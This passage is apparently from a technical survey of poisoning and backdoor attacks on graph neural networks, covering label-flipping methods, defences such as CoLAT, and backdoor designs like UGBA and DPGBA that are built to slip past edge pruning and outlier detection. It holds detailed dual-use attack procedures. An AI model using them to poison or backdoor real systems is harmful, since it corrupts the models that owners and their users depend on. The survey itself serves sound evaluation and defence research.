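A comparison needs a baseline like L1D-RND because some target nodes are so close to a class boundary that almost any new edge flips them, and retraining alone can flip a few more. On Cora with a GCN, a random change reached 13.20% before retraining and 15.33% after it. About 15 points of Nettack's 33.47% therefore required no search, which leaves it an advantage of about 18 points over random changes.

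A baseline also reveals unreliable results. When each attack changed one edge on PubMed against the PNA architecture, L1D-RND reached 39.33% after retraining, a random change reached 35.60% and Nettack reached 30.53%. The standard deviations for the two random methods were about 26 points, and L1D-RND's rate dropped to 19.60% when it could change two edges. These results vary too much to show that random edges are the better attack, but they also provide no evidence that Nettack's search helped.

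To test whether an attack does more than connect nodes of different classes, an evaluator can add a baseline that uses labels, since random changes don't test this. DICE is one such baseline for untargeted attacks. For targeted attacks, Zügner and colleagues compared Nettack with a method that links the target to random nodes from other classes. Both baselines need almost no compute, and they should have the same targets, budget and retraining as the attack under test.

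## Choosing poisoning attacks that change labels

An attacker can also falsify some of the training labels without changing any edges or features. Backdoor attacks may change labels too, but a label-flipping attack aims only to lower the model's overall accuracy.

### How a false label spreads

A false label affects a GCN through the training loss, rather than by travelling along edges as features do. The loss pulls the shared weights towards putting the mislabelled node in the wrong class. Because the GCN mixes neighbours' features into each node's representation, the node and its neighbours have overlapping representations. Weights that reproduce the false label therefore tend to misclassify the neighbours as well.

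*NoisyGL* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) measured how false labels affect a GCN's accuracy on neighbouring nodes, after replacing about 30% of the training labels with random wrong ones. On Cora, the GCN correctly classified 80.76% of the unlabelled nodes next to a correctly labelled node, 71.99% of those with no labelled neighbour, and 51.55% of those next to a falsely labelled node. On Amazon-Photo, a graph of products that people often buy together, the figures were 92.21%, 89.76% and 87.01%. Nodes have about 31 neighbours in Amazon-Photo and about 4 in Cora, so an Amazon-Photo node next to a false label is more likely to have correctly labelled neighbours too.

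A shortage of labels makes each false one more harmful. Suppose that, after averaging over neighbours, a typical red node has the value 0 and a typical blue node has the value 1. A simple classifier puts the boundary halfway between the mean of the nodes labelled red and the mean of the nodes labelled blue:

| Labels per class | False labels | Mean of "red" nodes | Mean of "blue" nodes | Boundary |
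|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | None | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 20 | 1 in each direction | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| 20 | 7 red nodes labelled blue | 0 | 0.74 | 0.37 |
| 200 | 7 red nodes labelled blue | 0 | 0.97 | 0.48 |
| 200 | 70 red nodes labelled blue | 0 | 0.74 | 0.37 |

Cora-ML has seven classes and usually 140 training labels, so flipping 5% of the labels means flipping seven. If the seven are flipped at random, each class loses and gains about one label, and the errors largely cancel. But if all seven are changed from red to blue, every red node with a value between 0.37 and 0.50 changes class.

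With ten times as many labels, an attacker needs seventy flips instead of seven to do the same damage. More labels therefore raise the number of flips needed, but do not necessarily change the share of labels that must be flipped. In *图神经网络的对抗标签翻转攻击与防御*, a Chinese-language explanation of the LafAK attack, Zhang (2021) reports experiments with the same pattern, in which accuracy was higher with more labels but fell at a similar rate under attack.

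Flipping a single training label can substantially lower a GCN's accuracy on a very small graph. Lingam, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2024), in *Rethinking Label Poisoning for GNNs*, cut Cora-ML down to 93 nodes in three classes, with 19 training labels, and tried every possible single-label flip. The worst one lowered accuracy from 81.27% to 64.36% on average. That search covers only 38 possibilities, but there are about $5 \times 10^{16}$ ways to flip seven of 140 labels among seven classes, too many to try exhaustively.

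### LafAK

Label flipping is also a two-level problem, but the attacker chooses labels instead of edges. The graph stays fixed, so the attacker can compute the averaged features $\hat{A}^2X$ once and reuse them for every candidate set of labels.

*Adversarial Label-Flipping Attack and Defense for Graph Neural Networks* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2020) introduced LafAK, the first label-flipping attack designed for GNNs. It replaces the inner level with a formula. Removing the ReLU makes the GCN linear, as in Nettack, and replacing the usual classification loss with squared error turns training into linear regression. The trained weights are then

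$$\theta^* = (\hat{X}_l^\top \hat{X}_l + \lambda I)^{-1}\hat{X}_l^\top y_l$$

where $\hat{X}_l$ holds the rows of $\hat{A}^2X$ for the labelled nodes, $y_l$ holds their labels as +1 or −1, and $\lambda$ keeps the weights small.

LafAK also has to approximate the outer level. It replaces accuracy, which changes in jumps, with a smooth function, and assigns each label a probability of being flipped, much as PGD does for edges. The attacker then flips the labels with the highest probabilities.

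According to Zhang, flipping 4 of 40 labels this way on PolBlogs lowered a GCN's accuracy by about 29%, while random flips lowered it by 2.51%. Accuracy on the training nodes hardly changed, because the GCN had memorised the false labels. An owner therefore can't assume the training labels are correct just because the model fits them well.

The +1 and −1 coding allows only two classes. On graphs with more than two, LafAK flips labels between the two most common classes and leaves the other labels unchanged.

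### The attack through label propagation

Liu, Huang and Yi (2022), in *Adversarial Label Poisoning Attack on Graph Neural Networks via Label Propagation*, simplified the inner level further. Label propagation is an older method that spreads known labels along the edges and has no weights to train. Earlier work had shown that it is closely related to GNNs that separate averaging over neighbours from the neural network. Their maximum gradient (MG) attack therefore ignores the network:

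1. Predict the unlabelled nodes by propagating the known labels.
2. Compute how strongly each known label affects the error of these predictions.
3. Change the labels with the largest gradients, up to the budget, to the highest-numbered class.
4. Repeat. Two rounds were usually enough.

One version spreads labels between nodes with similar features, so the attacker doesn't need to see the graph. Liu and colleagues found it about as effective as the versions that use the edges. They also found MG about as effective as LafAK.

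MG's loss treats class numbers as quantities, so mistaking class 0 for class 5 counts as a larger error than mistaking it for class 1. But the numbering is arbitrary, and renumbering the classes could change which labels the attack picks.

### The attacks of Lingam and colleagues

Lingam and colleagues kept LafAK's regression but extended it to any number of classes. They call this attack SGC, after the linear GNN it uses as a surrogate. Its predictions for the test nodes are $MH$, where $H$ is the table of training labels and

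$$M = \hat{X}_u(\hat{X}_l^\top \hat{X}_l + \lambda I)^{-1}\hat{X}_l^\top$$

Here $\hat{X}_u$ holds the averaged features of the test nodes, and $M_{ij}$ is the weight of training node $j$ in the prediction for test node $i$. Flipping node $j$ from class $a$ to class $b$ changes the total score that test nodes receive for their true classes by

$$c_j = \sum_{i \text{ in } b} M_{ij} - \sum_{i \text{ in } a} M_{ij}$$

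The effects of separate flips add up, so the attacker can find the exact optimum for the surrogate by choosing the flips with the most negative values. LafAK's gradient search only approximates an optimum. The remaining error comes from the surrogate, which has no ReLU and uses the wrong loss, and from using total score in place of accuracy.

The NTK attack uses the same regression, but its inputs come from a neural tangent kernel, a table of similarities between nodes that describes how an extremely wide network would learn. The kernel keeps the effect of the ReLU, but the attack still assumes squared error and infinite width.

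A third attack, META, differentiates through 15 steps of the actual GCN's training, much as Metattack does for edges. It doesn't need a simplified model, but it cuts training short and may choose a poor set of label flips.

Each attack has a binary version, such as SGC-BIN, that flips labels only between two classes. These versions were usually stronger, although the unrestricted attacker could have chosen the same flips. The unrestricted attacks appear to exploit peculiarities of the surrogate. With 30% of Cora-ML's labels flipped, training the victim with the usual loss instead of squared error raised its accuracy by 9.88 points under the unrestricted SGC attack but lowered it by 2.18 points under SGC-BIN.

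The attacks don't need all the information in their formulas. Replacing the true test labels with a model's predictions made almost no difference to SGC-BIN. An attacker who lacks the real edges can link each node to the 20 nodes with the most similar features. With 10% of Cora-ML's labels flipped, this version of SGC-BIN left accuracy at 74.83%, compared with 69.50% for full SGC-BIN and 73.98% for LafAK with the real graph.

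SGC-BIN is the best first choice for an evaluator. It also works on large graphs. On OGB-arXiv, flipping 5% of labels with SGC-BIN lowered accuracy to 48.20%, compared with 66.90% for random flips and 66.72% for MG. LafAK did not finish within the time limit. The unrestricted version is worth adding because it is sometimes stronger than a binary attack, as later results on Cora-ML show.

### Six faults in earlier tests

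Lingam and colleagues found that earlier studies had not given the model's owner a realistic chance to respond. They identified six faults:

- **Oversized validation sets.** Studies used 500 labels to tune a model trained on 140. A real owner would use more of them for training.
- **No spread across splits.** Results depend heavily on which nodes have labels, but the studies didn't report standard deviations across different choices.
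- **No defended models.** The attacks faced only ordinary GNNs.
- **Equal labels per class.** Real classes differ in size. Drawing labels at random gives the common classes more of them, which weakened the optimised attacks by up to 17 points.
- **Default settings.** Owners normally tune settings such as the learning rate. After trying just 20 combinations, an owner could recover much of the lost accuracy, and MG did no better than random flips at budgets of 5% and 15%.
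- **Clean validation labels.** This fault helped the owner, and poisoning these labels too made every attack stronger. An owner with clean validation labels could simply train on them. A GCN trained on 20 clean labels per class reached 85.30% on Cora-ML.

Correcting the faults weakened LafAK by about 9 points on Cora-ML, averaged across models. The table shows accuracy on Cora-ML before and after the corrections, so a lower figure means a stronger attack:

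| Attack | 5% flipped, old test | 5% flipped, corrected | 20% flipped, old test | 20% flipped, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LafAK | 66.43% | 76.38% | 55.94% | 63.49% |
| SGC-BIN | 66.80% | 76.57% | 49.12% | 55.55% |
| META | 61.80% | 79.80% | 50.30% | 61.60% |

The corrections also change the ranking. META was the strongest of the three at 5% in the old test and the weakest in the corrected one. A published ranking that relies on default settings and equal classes is therefore poor evidence about which attack to use. However, the corrections made LafAK stronger at some budgets on CiteSeer and PubMed.

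### Chosen flips and random noise

Few defences target label flips chosen by an attacker, so researchers often borrow methods designed for random label noise. Uniform noise gives each label the same chance of changing to any other class. Pair noise always changes a class to the same partner, so its errors reinforce one another. Wang and colleagues tested both on Cora, where 30% uniform noise lowered a GCN's accuracy from 80.66% to 71.06% and 30% pair noise lowered it to 65.36%.

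Binary attacks resemble pair noise, except that the attacker also picks the nodes where a false label does the most damage. Noise defences generally assume that label errors do not depend on a node's features or position. Some estimate how often each class is mislabelled as another, but Wang and colleagues found that these methods typically failed to learn these rates from so few labels. Others treat the labels that the model fits easily as correct, which is risky when a GCN memorises false labels.

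A defence's performance against label noise has been a poor predictor of its performance against attacks. RTGNN, which corrects suspicious labels during training, had reportedly recovered much of the accuracy lost to pair noise at rates up to 40%, but Lingam and colleagues severely reduced its accuracy by flipping 10% of labels.

The flips are also hard to spot from the graph as a whole. Even at a budget of 30%, SGC-BIN lowered Cora-ML's homophily ratio only from 0.82 to 0.77.

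### Contrastive adversarial training

Bissessur, Bal and Muehlebach (2026), in *Contrastive Adversarial Training for Robust Graph Neural Networks under Label Poisoning*, proposed a defence against chosen flips called CoLAT. It deliberately changes labels during training, so that the classifier learns to cope with false ones:

1. Update the classifier on the current labels.
2. Train a second network, the detector, to give linked nodes similar representations if their labels match and different ones if they don't. This is the contrastive part.
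3. Score each labelled node by how badly it fits with its neighbours.
4. Give the worst-fitting nodes the labels that most increase the classifier's loss, and repeat.

The detector's loss compares the labels at both ends of every edge, but only a small fraction of nodes have training labels, and the paper doesn't explain how the loss handles the rest.

Bissessur and colleagues used Lingam and colleagues' corrected protocol and data splits for the three citation graphs. They tested LafAK, NTK and the unrestricted multi-class attack, which they call SMulti. The table gives accuracy on Cora-ML with clean labels and with 20% of labels flipped. CP, the defence published with LafAK, adds the task of predicting each node's community. The next three are noise defences.

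| Training method | Clean labels | LafAK | NTK | SMulti |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended GCN | 82.70% | 61.45% | 53.78% | 49.32% |
| CP | 81.22% | 61.00% | 53.34% | 58.02% |
| PIGNN | 82.36% | 59.36% | 51.63% | 69.12% |
| RTGNN | 62.97% | 55.91% | 47.84% | 51.54% |
| CRGNN | 80.88% | 60.66% | 54.29% | 49.27% |
| CoLAT | 83.77% | 70.08% | 66.89% | 74.66% |

The noise defences did little or nothing against the two binary attacks. PIGNN helped considerably against SMulti, possibly because label flips spread over many classes are more like random noise. RTGNN's low accuracy on clean labels suggests it was a weak baseline here, perhaps because of its settings.

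CoLAT's advantage was often largest under heavy poisoning. When NTK flipped 30% of labels, CoLAT raised accuracy from 35.20% to 76.36% on PubMed, but only from 33.19% to 42.86% on CiteSeer. On OGB-arXiv, accuracy at the same budget was 61.84% with CoLAT and 47.41% without it. The attacks on OGB-arXiv were approximate because Bissessur and colleagues had to compute them separately on pieces of the graph.

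CoLAT probably works by constantly changing labels, which stops the classifier from memorising any particular false one. Cleaning the labels isn't the main reason it works. In one test on Cora-ML, it restored 10 of 28 poisoned labels but made 13 correct ones false, leaving 31 false labels, yet accuracy rose by 12 points. When Bissessur and colleagues used the detector to correct labels just once before training, the gain under NTK at 20% fell from about 13 points to 1.

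On clean labels, CoLAT was slightly more accurate than the undefended GCN on the three citation graphs and two co-author graphs. It was slightly less accurate on Amazon-Photo (88.00% against 88.53%) and OGB-arXiv (70.55% against 70.86%). The drop was larger on heterophilous graphs, where neighbours normally have different labels. Accuracy fell from 29.42% to 27.77% on Actor, a graph of actors who appear together, and from 44.11% to 38.91% on Amazon-ratings, a product graph.

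The results on the co-author graphs need checking. CRGNN's four results under SMulti on Coauthor-Physics are identical to its CiteSeer results, including the standard deviations, so one set was almost certainly copied by mistake. Other defences beat CoLAT in four of the 18 settings on these graphs, but the text mentions only one.

The tests do not include SGC-BIN, the strongest attack on average in Lingam and colleagues' experiments, or any attack designed with knowledge of CoLAT. Certificates against label poisoning exist, but CoLAT does not come with one.

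## Choosing backdoor attacks that relabel the poisoned examples

The most direct way to plant a backdoor is a dirty-label attack, in which the victim trains on examples that carry both a trigger and a false label. The first of these attacks covered here, SBA, was followed by GTA, UGBA and DPGBA, each of which addressed a weakness of the one before.

### The common procedure

The attacker poisons some examples, the victim trains on them, and the attacker attaches a trigger to new inputs at test time. In node classification, the attacker usually picks unlabelled nodes of the training graph, attaches a trigger to each and labels them all as the target class. The trigger is typically about three new nodes with their own features and edges, plus an edge joining them to the poisoned node.

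The victim's training loss then has two parts:

$$\sum_{v \in V_L} \ell\left(f(v), y_v\right) + \sum_{v \in V_P} \ell\left(f(v + g_v), y_t\right)$$

Here $V_L$ is the set of correctly labelled nodes, $V_P$ is the set of poisoned nodes, $g_v$ is the trigger on node $v$, and $y_t$ is the target class. The poisoned nodes come from different classes and have little in common except their triggers, so learning the trigger is the easiest way to reduce the second sum.

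In graph classification, the poisoned examples are whole graphs that already have labels, and the attacker replaces those labels.

The attacker needs access to the data both before training and at test time, but doesn't need to know the victim model's architecture. The usual measure of effectiveness is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of triggered test inputs that the model assigns to the target class.

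### SBA

SBA, the subgraph-based backdoor attack, uses a random subgraph as its trigger. Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2020), in *Backdoor Attacks to Graph Neural Networks*, designed it for graph classification. It has four settings:

- **Trigger size** is the number of nodes in the trigger, $t$.
- **Trigger density** is the share of node pairs that have an edge. A trigger with $e$ edges has density $2e/(t(t-1))$.
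- **Synthesis method** is the rule that generates the subgraph. By default, each pair of trigger nodes gets an edge with the same probability.
- **Poisoning intensity** is the share of training graphs that the attacker poisons.

The attacker inserts the trigger by picking $t$ nodes of a graph at random and replacing the edges among them with the trigger's edges. In a Twitter dataset for detecting fake users, each graph contains one user and the accounts connected to that user, and has about 63 nodes on average. With the default settings, the trigger covers 13 nodes and has about 62 edges, and the attacker poisons 49 of the 987 training graphs.

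A fully connected trigger would be easy to detect, but a very natural-looking one is hard for the model to learn. Triggers from two generators that imitate real networks were less successful than purely random ones. Later attacks all face this conflict between making a trigger easy to learn and making it hard to notice.

The model seems to learn a type of structure rather than one exact subgraph. When Zhang and colleagues generated a new random trigger for every graph, the attack succeeded 81% of the time on Twitter, compared with 82% for a single fixed trigger. A defence that searches for one repeated subgraph could therefore miss the attack.

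They also measured how often graphs from other classes ended up in the target class when only some of the data carried the trigger:

| Graphs with the trigger | Bitcoin | Twitter | COLLAB |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 19% | 25% |
| Training graphs only | 45% | 28% | 37% |
| Test graphs only | 51% | 24% | 52% |
| Both | 78% | 82% | 75% |

Bitcoin is a dataset for detecting fraudulent transactions, and COLLAB contains researchers' collaboration networks. On COLLAB, the trigger caused a model trained on clean data to assign 52% of graphs to the target class. The backdoor therefore added only 23 percentage points. Few later papers include this comparison with a clean model, although it is just as important for learned triggers.

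In *Unnoticeable Backdoor Attacks on Graph Neural Networks*, Dai, Lin and colleagues (2023) tested two versions of SBA for node classification that attach new nodes. SBA-Samp copies the features of randomly chosen real nodes. SBA-Gen draws features from a normal distribution with the same mean and variance as the real nodes' features.

### GTA

The graph trojaning attack (GTA) replaces the random trigger with a generator, a small neural network that designs a trigger for each input. Xi, Pang and colleagues (2020) argued in *Graph Backdoor* that a universal trigger is less effective because it ignores the differences between graphs, and that it gives defenders a shared pattern to look for.

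For each graph, the attack works like this:

1. Start from a randomly chosen subgraph of the required size.
2. Encode each of its nodes, using the node's features and its surroundings.
3. Generate the trigger from these encodings. Two trigger nodes get an edge if their transformed encodings have a cosine similarity of at least 0.5, and a learned layer gives each node new features.
4. Find the part of the graph that most resembles the trigger, measured by the number of edges that would have to change, and replace it.
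5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, because the best trigger and the best place for it depend on each other.

The attacker alternates between training the generator and training the GNN. One loss brings the representations of triggered graphs closer to those of clean graphs in the target class. The other keeps the GNN's representations of clean graphs close to those of the original model. As printed, this second loss doesn't include the trigger, and the original model already minimises it perfectly, so anyone who reimplements the attack also has to train the GNN on triggered graphs.

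In the original GTA, the attacker changes the weights of a pre-trained GNN and publishes the altered model, rather than poisoning the victim's training data. The victim then adds a classifier and fine-tunes the system. Xi and colleagues reported success rates above 91.4% for graph classification and above 69.1% for node classification in this setting.

Yang and colleagues, however, describe GTA as a data-poisoning attack, and later papers usually test it as one. In those tests, the attacker trains the generator against a surrogate model and poisons randomly chosen nodes, then the victim trains a new model. The original success rates are weak evidence of how well this version works, so a benchmark should state which version it runs.

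As a data-poisoning attack, GTA needs fewer poisoned nodes than SBA, but still a considerable number. Dai and colleagues measured these success rates on OGB-arXiv with GraphSAGE as the victim and three trigger nodes per poisoned node:

| Poisoned nodes | SBA-Samp | SBA-Gen | GTA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 0.06% | 0.08% | 37.4% |
| 240 | 1.7% | 18.1% | 62.4% |
| 800 | 34.5% | 54.3% | 82.7% |
| 2,400 | 75.5% | 85.9% | 94.8% |

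GTA's triggers are also easy to remove. With 2,400 poisoned nodes, deleting the 10% of edges that connected the least similar nodes cut GTA's success rate from 94.8% to 1.4%.

### How UGBA chooses nodes and builds triggers

UGBA, the unnoticeable graph backdoor attack, tries to solve both problems by deliberately selecting the nodes to poison and training the generator to make triggers that resemble the nodes they attach to.

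Random selection can waste the budget on several nearly identical nodes. UGBA instead looks for typical nodes from across the graph:

1. Train a GCN on the labelled nodes and use it to compute a representation $h_v$ of every node.
2. For each class except the target class, take the unlabelled nodes that the GCN assigns to it and group them into $K$ clusters.
3. Give each node a score, where $h_c$ is the centre of its cluster:

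$$m(v) = \lVert h_v - h_c \rVert_2 + \lambda \deg(v)$$

4. Choose the same number of nodes from each cluster, $\Delta_P / ((C-1)K)$, where $\Delta_P$ is the budget of poisoned nodes and $C$ is the number of classes.

The first term measures how far a node is from the centre, so typical nodes have low values. The second penalises nodes with many neighbours, because a false label on such a node can noticeably lower clean accuracy. The best candidates should therefore have the lowest scores, but the paper's main text and an appendix both say to pick the highest.

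With $\lambda = 0.01$, a node at distance 0.2 with 50 neighbours scores 0.70, and one at distance 0.5 with three neighbours scores 0.53. The second is the better choice by the paper's reasoning. Picking the highest scores would favour unusual nodes and hubs, so anyone who reimplements UGBA should check the sign in the released code.

The trigger generator is a two-layer network that takes the features of the node to attack and outputs the features and edges of its trigger. A similarity loss penalises edges between dissimilar nodes:

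$$L_c = \sum_{v} \sum_{(j,k) \in E_v} \max\left(0,\ T - \cos(x_j, x_k)\right)$$

The set $E_v$ contains the edges inside the trigger and the edge joining it to $v$, and $x_j$ and $x_k$ are the features of the two nodes an edge connects. If the threshold $T$ is 0.8, an edge with similarity 0.9 adds nothing to the loss and one with similarity 0.5 adds 0.3. Dai and colleagues set $T$ to 0.8 on OGB-arXiv, where linked nodes are very similar, and to 0.5 on their other three graphs.

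Finding the best triggers is again a two-level problem, which UGBA handles by alternating between the model and the generator:

1. Keep the generator fixed and train a GCN surrogate on the poisoned graph for five steps.
2. Keep the surrogate fixed and update the generator once, to lower $L_g + \beta L_c$. Here $L_g$ is the surrogate's loss for assigning triggered nodes to the target class, and $\beta$ sets the importance of similarity.
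3. Repeat, then use the finished generator to make the triggers for the poisoned nodes.

UGBA's generator update does not account for how a change in the triggers would alter the surrogate's weights. Metattack lost nearly all its strength on Cora-ML without the corresponding term. UGBA probably works without it because the surrogate keeps training on the latest triggers, so each generator update is computed on a model that is already backdoored.

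Training took about 42 seconds on OGB-arXiv, compared with 38 seconds for GTA. Generating a trigger for a new target node then takes under two milliseconds, whereas Nettack has to run a new search for every target.

### What UGBA achieved in 2023

Dai and colleagues tested UGBA in the inductive setting, with 20% of the nodes held out. On OGB-arXiv they poisoned 160 of 169,343 nodes and attached a three-node trigger to each. The table shows success rates averaged over GCN, GraphSAGE and GAT, a GNN that learns how much weight to give each neighbour. The last column shows the rates after also discarding the labels of nodes on the deleted edges.

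| Attack | No defence | Edge pruning | Pruning and discarding labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| SBA-Samp | 0.65% | 0.03% | 0.16% |
| SBA-Gen | 11.26% | 0.01% | 0.02% |
| GTA | 75.01% | 0.01% | 0.03% |
| UGBA | 96.59% | 93.07% | 90.95% |

Clean accuracy without a defence was 64.10%, compared with 65.50% for a model trained on the clean graph.

The attacker poisoned 160 nodes, less than 0.1% of the graph, and added 480 trigger nodes. Because only about 10% of nodes had labels, the false labels made up roughly 1% of all training labels. A benchmark should report the number of trigger nodes and the share of false labels as well as the share of poisoned nodes, which alone makes the attack look smaller than it was.

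Without a defence, UGBA's advantage was much smaller on small graphs. Against a GCN on Cora, GTA succeeded 98.9% of the time and UGBA 98.8%. Carefully choosing which nodes to poison matters most when the attacker can poison only a tiny share of a large graph.

Triggers can be small. On OGB-arXiv with a GCN victim, one-node triggers succeeded 83.0% of the time and two-node triggers 98.9%. Success then stayed level up to four nodes and dipped to 97.8% at five. With pruning and discarded labels, it fell from 94.2% at four nodes to 89.0% at five. The paper's claim that success rises with trigger size therefore holds only from one node to two.

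Ablations support both parts of the design. When Dai and colleagues picked the poisoned nodes at random, success fell and varied much more between runs. When they removed the similarity loss, success fell sharply under pruning with discarded labels. A separate comparison on PubMed also favours the clustering method. UGBA succeeded 96.3% of the time against a GCN, compared with 55.1% for GBAST, an earlier attack that chooses nodes by centrality.

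They also compared UGBA with TDGIA and AGIA, two evasion attacks that connect fake nodes to the targets of a trained model. On OGB-arXiv, UGBA succeeded 95.39% of the time and AGIA 74.00% against RobustGCN, a GNN designed to resist attacks. Against GNNGuard, which gives less weight to edges between dissimilar nodes, the rates were 96.88% and 42.58%. TDGIA's results were almost the same as AGIA's.

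The comparison is unequal because UGBA's attacker had already changed the training graph and added 160 false labels, while the other two could act only after training. The gap of 21 to 54 points mainly shows how valuable access to the training data is, and is weak evidence that UGBA designs better fake nodes.

### DPGBA

UGBA's triggers have their own weakness, because cosine similarity compares only the direction of two feature vectors, not their size. A trigger node with features (10, 10) counts as perfectly similar to a real node with features (1, 1). A GCN sums the features of a node's neighbours, so this trigger node has ten times the influence of an ordinary neighbour with the same degree. A generator with no limit on feature size therefore learns to produce very large features.

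Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Graph Backdoor Attacks*, showed that this makes the triggers easy to find. They trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses data and then reconstructs it, and removed the 3% of nodes it reconstructed worst. This reduced the success rates of GTA and UGBA to zero. SBA's triggers mostly survived because their features follow the statistics of real nodes, but SBA rarely succeeded even without this defense.

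Their own attack, DPGBA (distribution-preserving graph backdoor attack), trains the generator against a discriminator, a second network that tries to tell trigger nodes from real ones:

$$\min_{\text{generator}}\ \max_{\text{discriminator}}\ \sum_{v \in V_s} \log D(v) + \sum_{g} \log\left(1 - D(g)\right)$$

$D$ is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that a node is real. The discriminator is trained to raise the total and the generator to lower it, so the triggers gradually become harder to distinguish from real nodes. $V_s$ leaves out real nodes that an autoencoder reconstructs badly. Otherwise, the generator could fool the discriminator with triggers that resemble the graph's outliers, and outlier detection would still remove them.

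Triggers that look like ordinary nodes are harder for the victim model to learn, so DPGBA adds two components to make up for this:

- A memorisation loss pulls the surrogate's representations of triggered nodes towards one another and towards real nodes of the target class, and away from the other classes.
- A weight of $e^{-p}$ on each node makes the generator concentrate on difficult cases, where $p$ is the surrogate's probability for the target class. A node with $p = 0.1$ gets a weight of 0.90, and one with $p = 0.9$ gets 0.41.

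As printed, the memorisation loss takes the logarithm of a ratio of cosine similarities, but these similarities can be negative, which can leave the logarithm undefined. Contrastive losses normally exponentiate the similarities first, and a new implementation would need to do something similar.

The table gives success rates averaged over the same three architectures. Flickr is a graph of 89,250 images.

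| Attack | PubMed, no defence | PubMed, outlier detection | Flickr, no defence | Flickr, outlier detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SBA-Gen | 34.4% | 33.5% | 0% | 0% |
| GTA | 88.1% | 0% | 88.6% | 0% |
| UGBA | 92.5% | 0% | 94.9% | 0% |
| DPGBA | 92.6% | 91.8% | 96.4% | 94.8% |

The exact zeros on PubMed probably mean that the evaluation counted every removed trigger as a failed attack. Even a clean model would assign some nodes to the target class.

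DPGBA achieved these results with larger budgets than UGBA used in 2023, poisoning 565 nodes instead of 160 on OGB-arXiv and 160 instead of 80 on Flickr. Zhang, Lin and colleagues also went back to choosing the nodes at random. Every attack in their tables had the same budget, so the comparison is fair, but it does not show how DPGBA performs with only 160 poisoned nodes on OGB-arXiv. Combining DPGBA with UGBA's node selection would be an obvious test.

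The main defence test also favours DPGBA because the defence finds outliers with DOMINANT, the same autoencoder method that selects $V_s$. Zhang, Lin and colleagues did try other outlier detectors and reported that the triggers passed those too.

In DPGBA's ablations, outlier detection removed almost all triggers when the discriminator was left out, and the attack succeeded less often without the memorisation loss. UGBA's similarity constraint compares a trigger with the node it attaches to, while DPGBA's in-distribution constraint compares it with real nodes in general.

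### The neighbouring backdoor

*Neighboring Backdoor Attacks on Graph Convolutional Network* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2022) presents an attack on GCNs in which the trigger is one new node. Connecting it to any target node makes the GCN predict the target class for that node. The attacker skips the common steps of adding false labels and retraining or altering the model.

The fastest version starts by removing the ReLU from the GCN, as Nettack does, so that the weight matrices merge into one. Let $w_c$ be the column of this matrix for class $c$, with one weight per feature. The attacker computes

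$$\delta_t = \sum_{c} (w_c - w_t)$$

for the target class $t$ and gives the trigger node the $q$ features with the lowest values. Suppose there are three classes, and a word has weight 2 for the target class and weights 0.5 and −1 for the other two. Its value is −1.5 + (−3), or −4.5, which makes it a good choice.

The formula doesn't depend on the target node, so one trigger node works across the whole graph. However, it lowers the *sum* of the target's margins against the other classes, while a successful attack has to beat each class separately. The attack could therefore still fail against one strong competing class.

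Chen and colleagues reported success rates of almost 100% on two citation networks and two social networks. Clean accuracy cannot fall, because nothing changes until the attacker adds the trigger node's edge. But the attacker has to know the model's weights. Because the change comes after training, this is really an evasion attack with a reusable trigger.

If one well-chosen node can mislead a clean GCN, the learned triggers of GTA, UGBA and DPGBA may also work partly through ordinary evasion. An evaluator can check this by attaching the same triggers to test nodes and classifying them with a model trained on clean data, as Zhang and colleagues did for SBA.

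### SBAG

*A Semantic Backdoor Attack against Graph Convolutional Networks* (Dai and Xiong, 2023) presents SBAG, a backdoor attack on graph classification. Its trigger is a type of node that already occurs in the data, such as a particular chemical element in a molecule. The attacker changes only labels, and some unmodified test graphs then activate the backdoor.

The AIDS dataset contains 2,000 molecules, classified as active or inactive. In Dai and Xiong's example, the attacker wants to poison 2% of them, or 40 graphs:

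1. For each type of node, count the graphs outside the target class that contain it.
2. Choose the type whose count is closest to 40. Here it is type 7, which occurs in 49 such graphs.
3. Set the features of the type-7 nodes in each of these 49 graphs to zero, and measure how much a clean model's confidence changes.
4. Relabel the 40 graphs with the largest changes as the target class.

After this, only nine graphs with the trigger are still correctly labeled as the other class, so training encourages the model to associate type 7 with the target class.

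On three of the four datasets, poisoning 3% of the training graphs made the attack succeed on 99.9% of unmodified test graphs that contained the trigger. The attack required a higher poisoning rate than some of the others. With 1% of training graphs poisoned, it succeeded only 20.77% of the time on AIDS. On ENZYMES, a small protein dataset, reaching 99.9% required poisoning 5% of the training graphs, which lowered accuracy on other graphs from 40.28% to 32.91%.

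For graphs without the trigger, the attacker can replace existing nodes with trigger nodes. On AIDS, replacing two nodes gave a success rate of 99.87%. On PROTEINS, it took 16 replacements to reach 82.02%, and the graphs have only 39 nodes on average, so the change is not subtle.

The accuracy figures exclude unmodified graphs from the other classes that already contain the trigger, because Dai and Xiong count those as attack inputs. An owner with a trusted test set would see the model's errors on these graphs, especially after checking accuracy separately for graphs that contain each type of node.

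### CP-GBA

The attacks up to DPGBA assume that the victim uses supervised training. Liu and Li (2025), in *Cross-Paradigm Graph Backdoor Attacks with Promptable Subgraph Triggers*, tested attacks under two other training methods. In graph contrastive learning, a GNN first learns without labels by matching its representations of altered copies of the same graph. In graph prompt learning, the victim keeps a pre-trained GNN fixed and learns small additions to its input.

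Triggers that GTA, UGBA and DPGBA had trained against a supervised GCN succeeded only 21.3%, 38.2% and 19.6% of the time against a prompt-learning victim on PubMed, compared with 88% to 93% against supervised victims. But the prompt-learning model was only 43.3% accurate on clean data with three classes, so few owners would use it. The paper's supervised figures for GAT are also identical to the three-architecture averages that Zhang, Lin and colleagues had published, which suggests that they don't come from a new experiment.

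CP-GBA builds a reusable pool of triggers instead of a generator:

1. Sample small subgraphs around real nodes of the target class, cluster them and keep the most typical ones.
2. For each poisoned node, choose the trigger from the pool that is most similar to it.
3. Keep the triggers fixed and train a prompt and a classifier on top of a frozen GNN.
4. Keep the prompt and classifier fixed and adjust the triggers, using a similarity loss like UGBA's.
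5. Repeat steps 3 and 4.

The following success rates are averages over supervised, contrastive and prompt-learning victims, without a defence:

| Attack | Cora | PubMed | Facebook | OGB-arXiv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SBA | 50% | 62% | 22% | 19% |
| GTA | 50% | 68% | 41% | 24% |
| UGBA | 63% | 70% | 65% | 70% |
| DPGBA | 44% | 67% | 48% | 73% |
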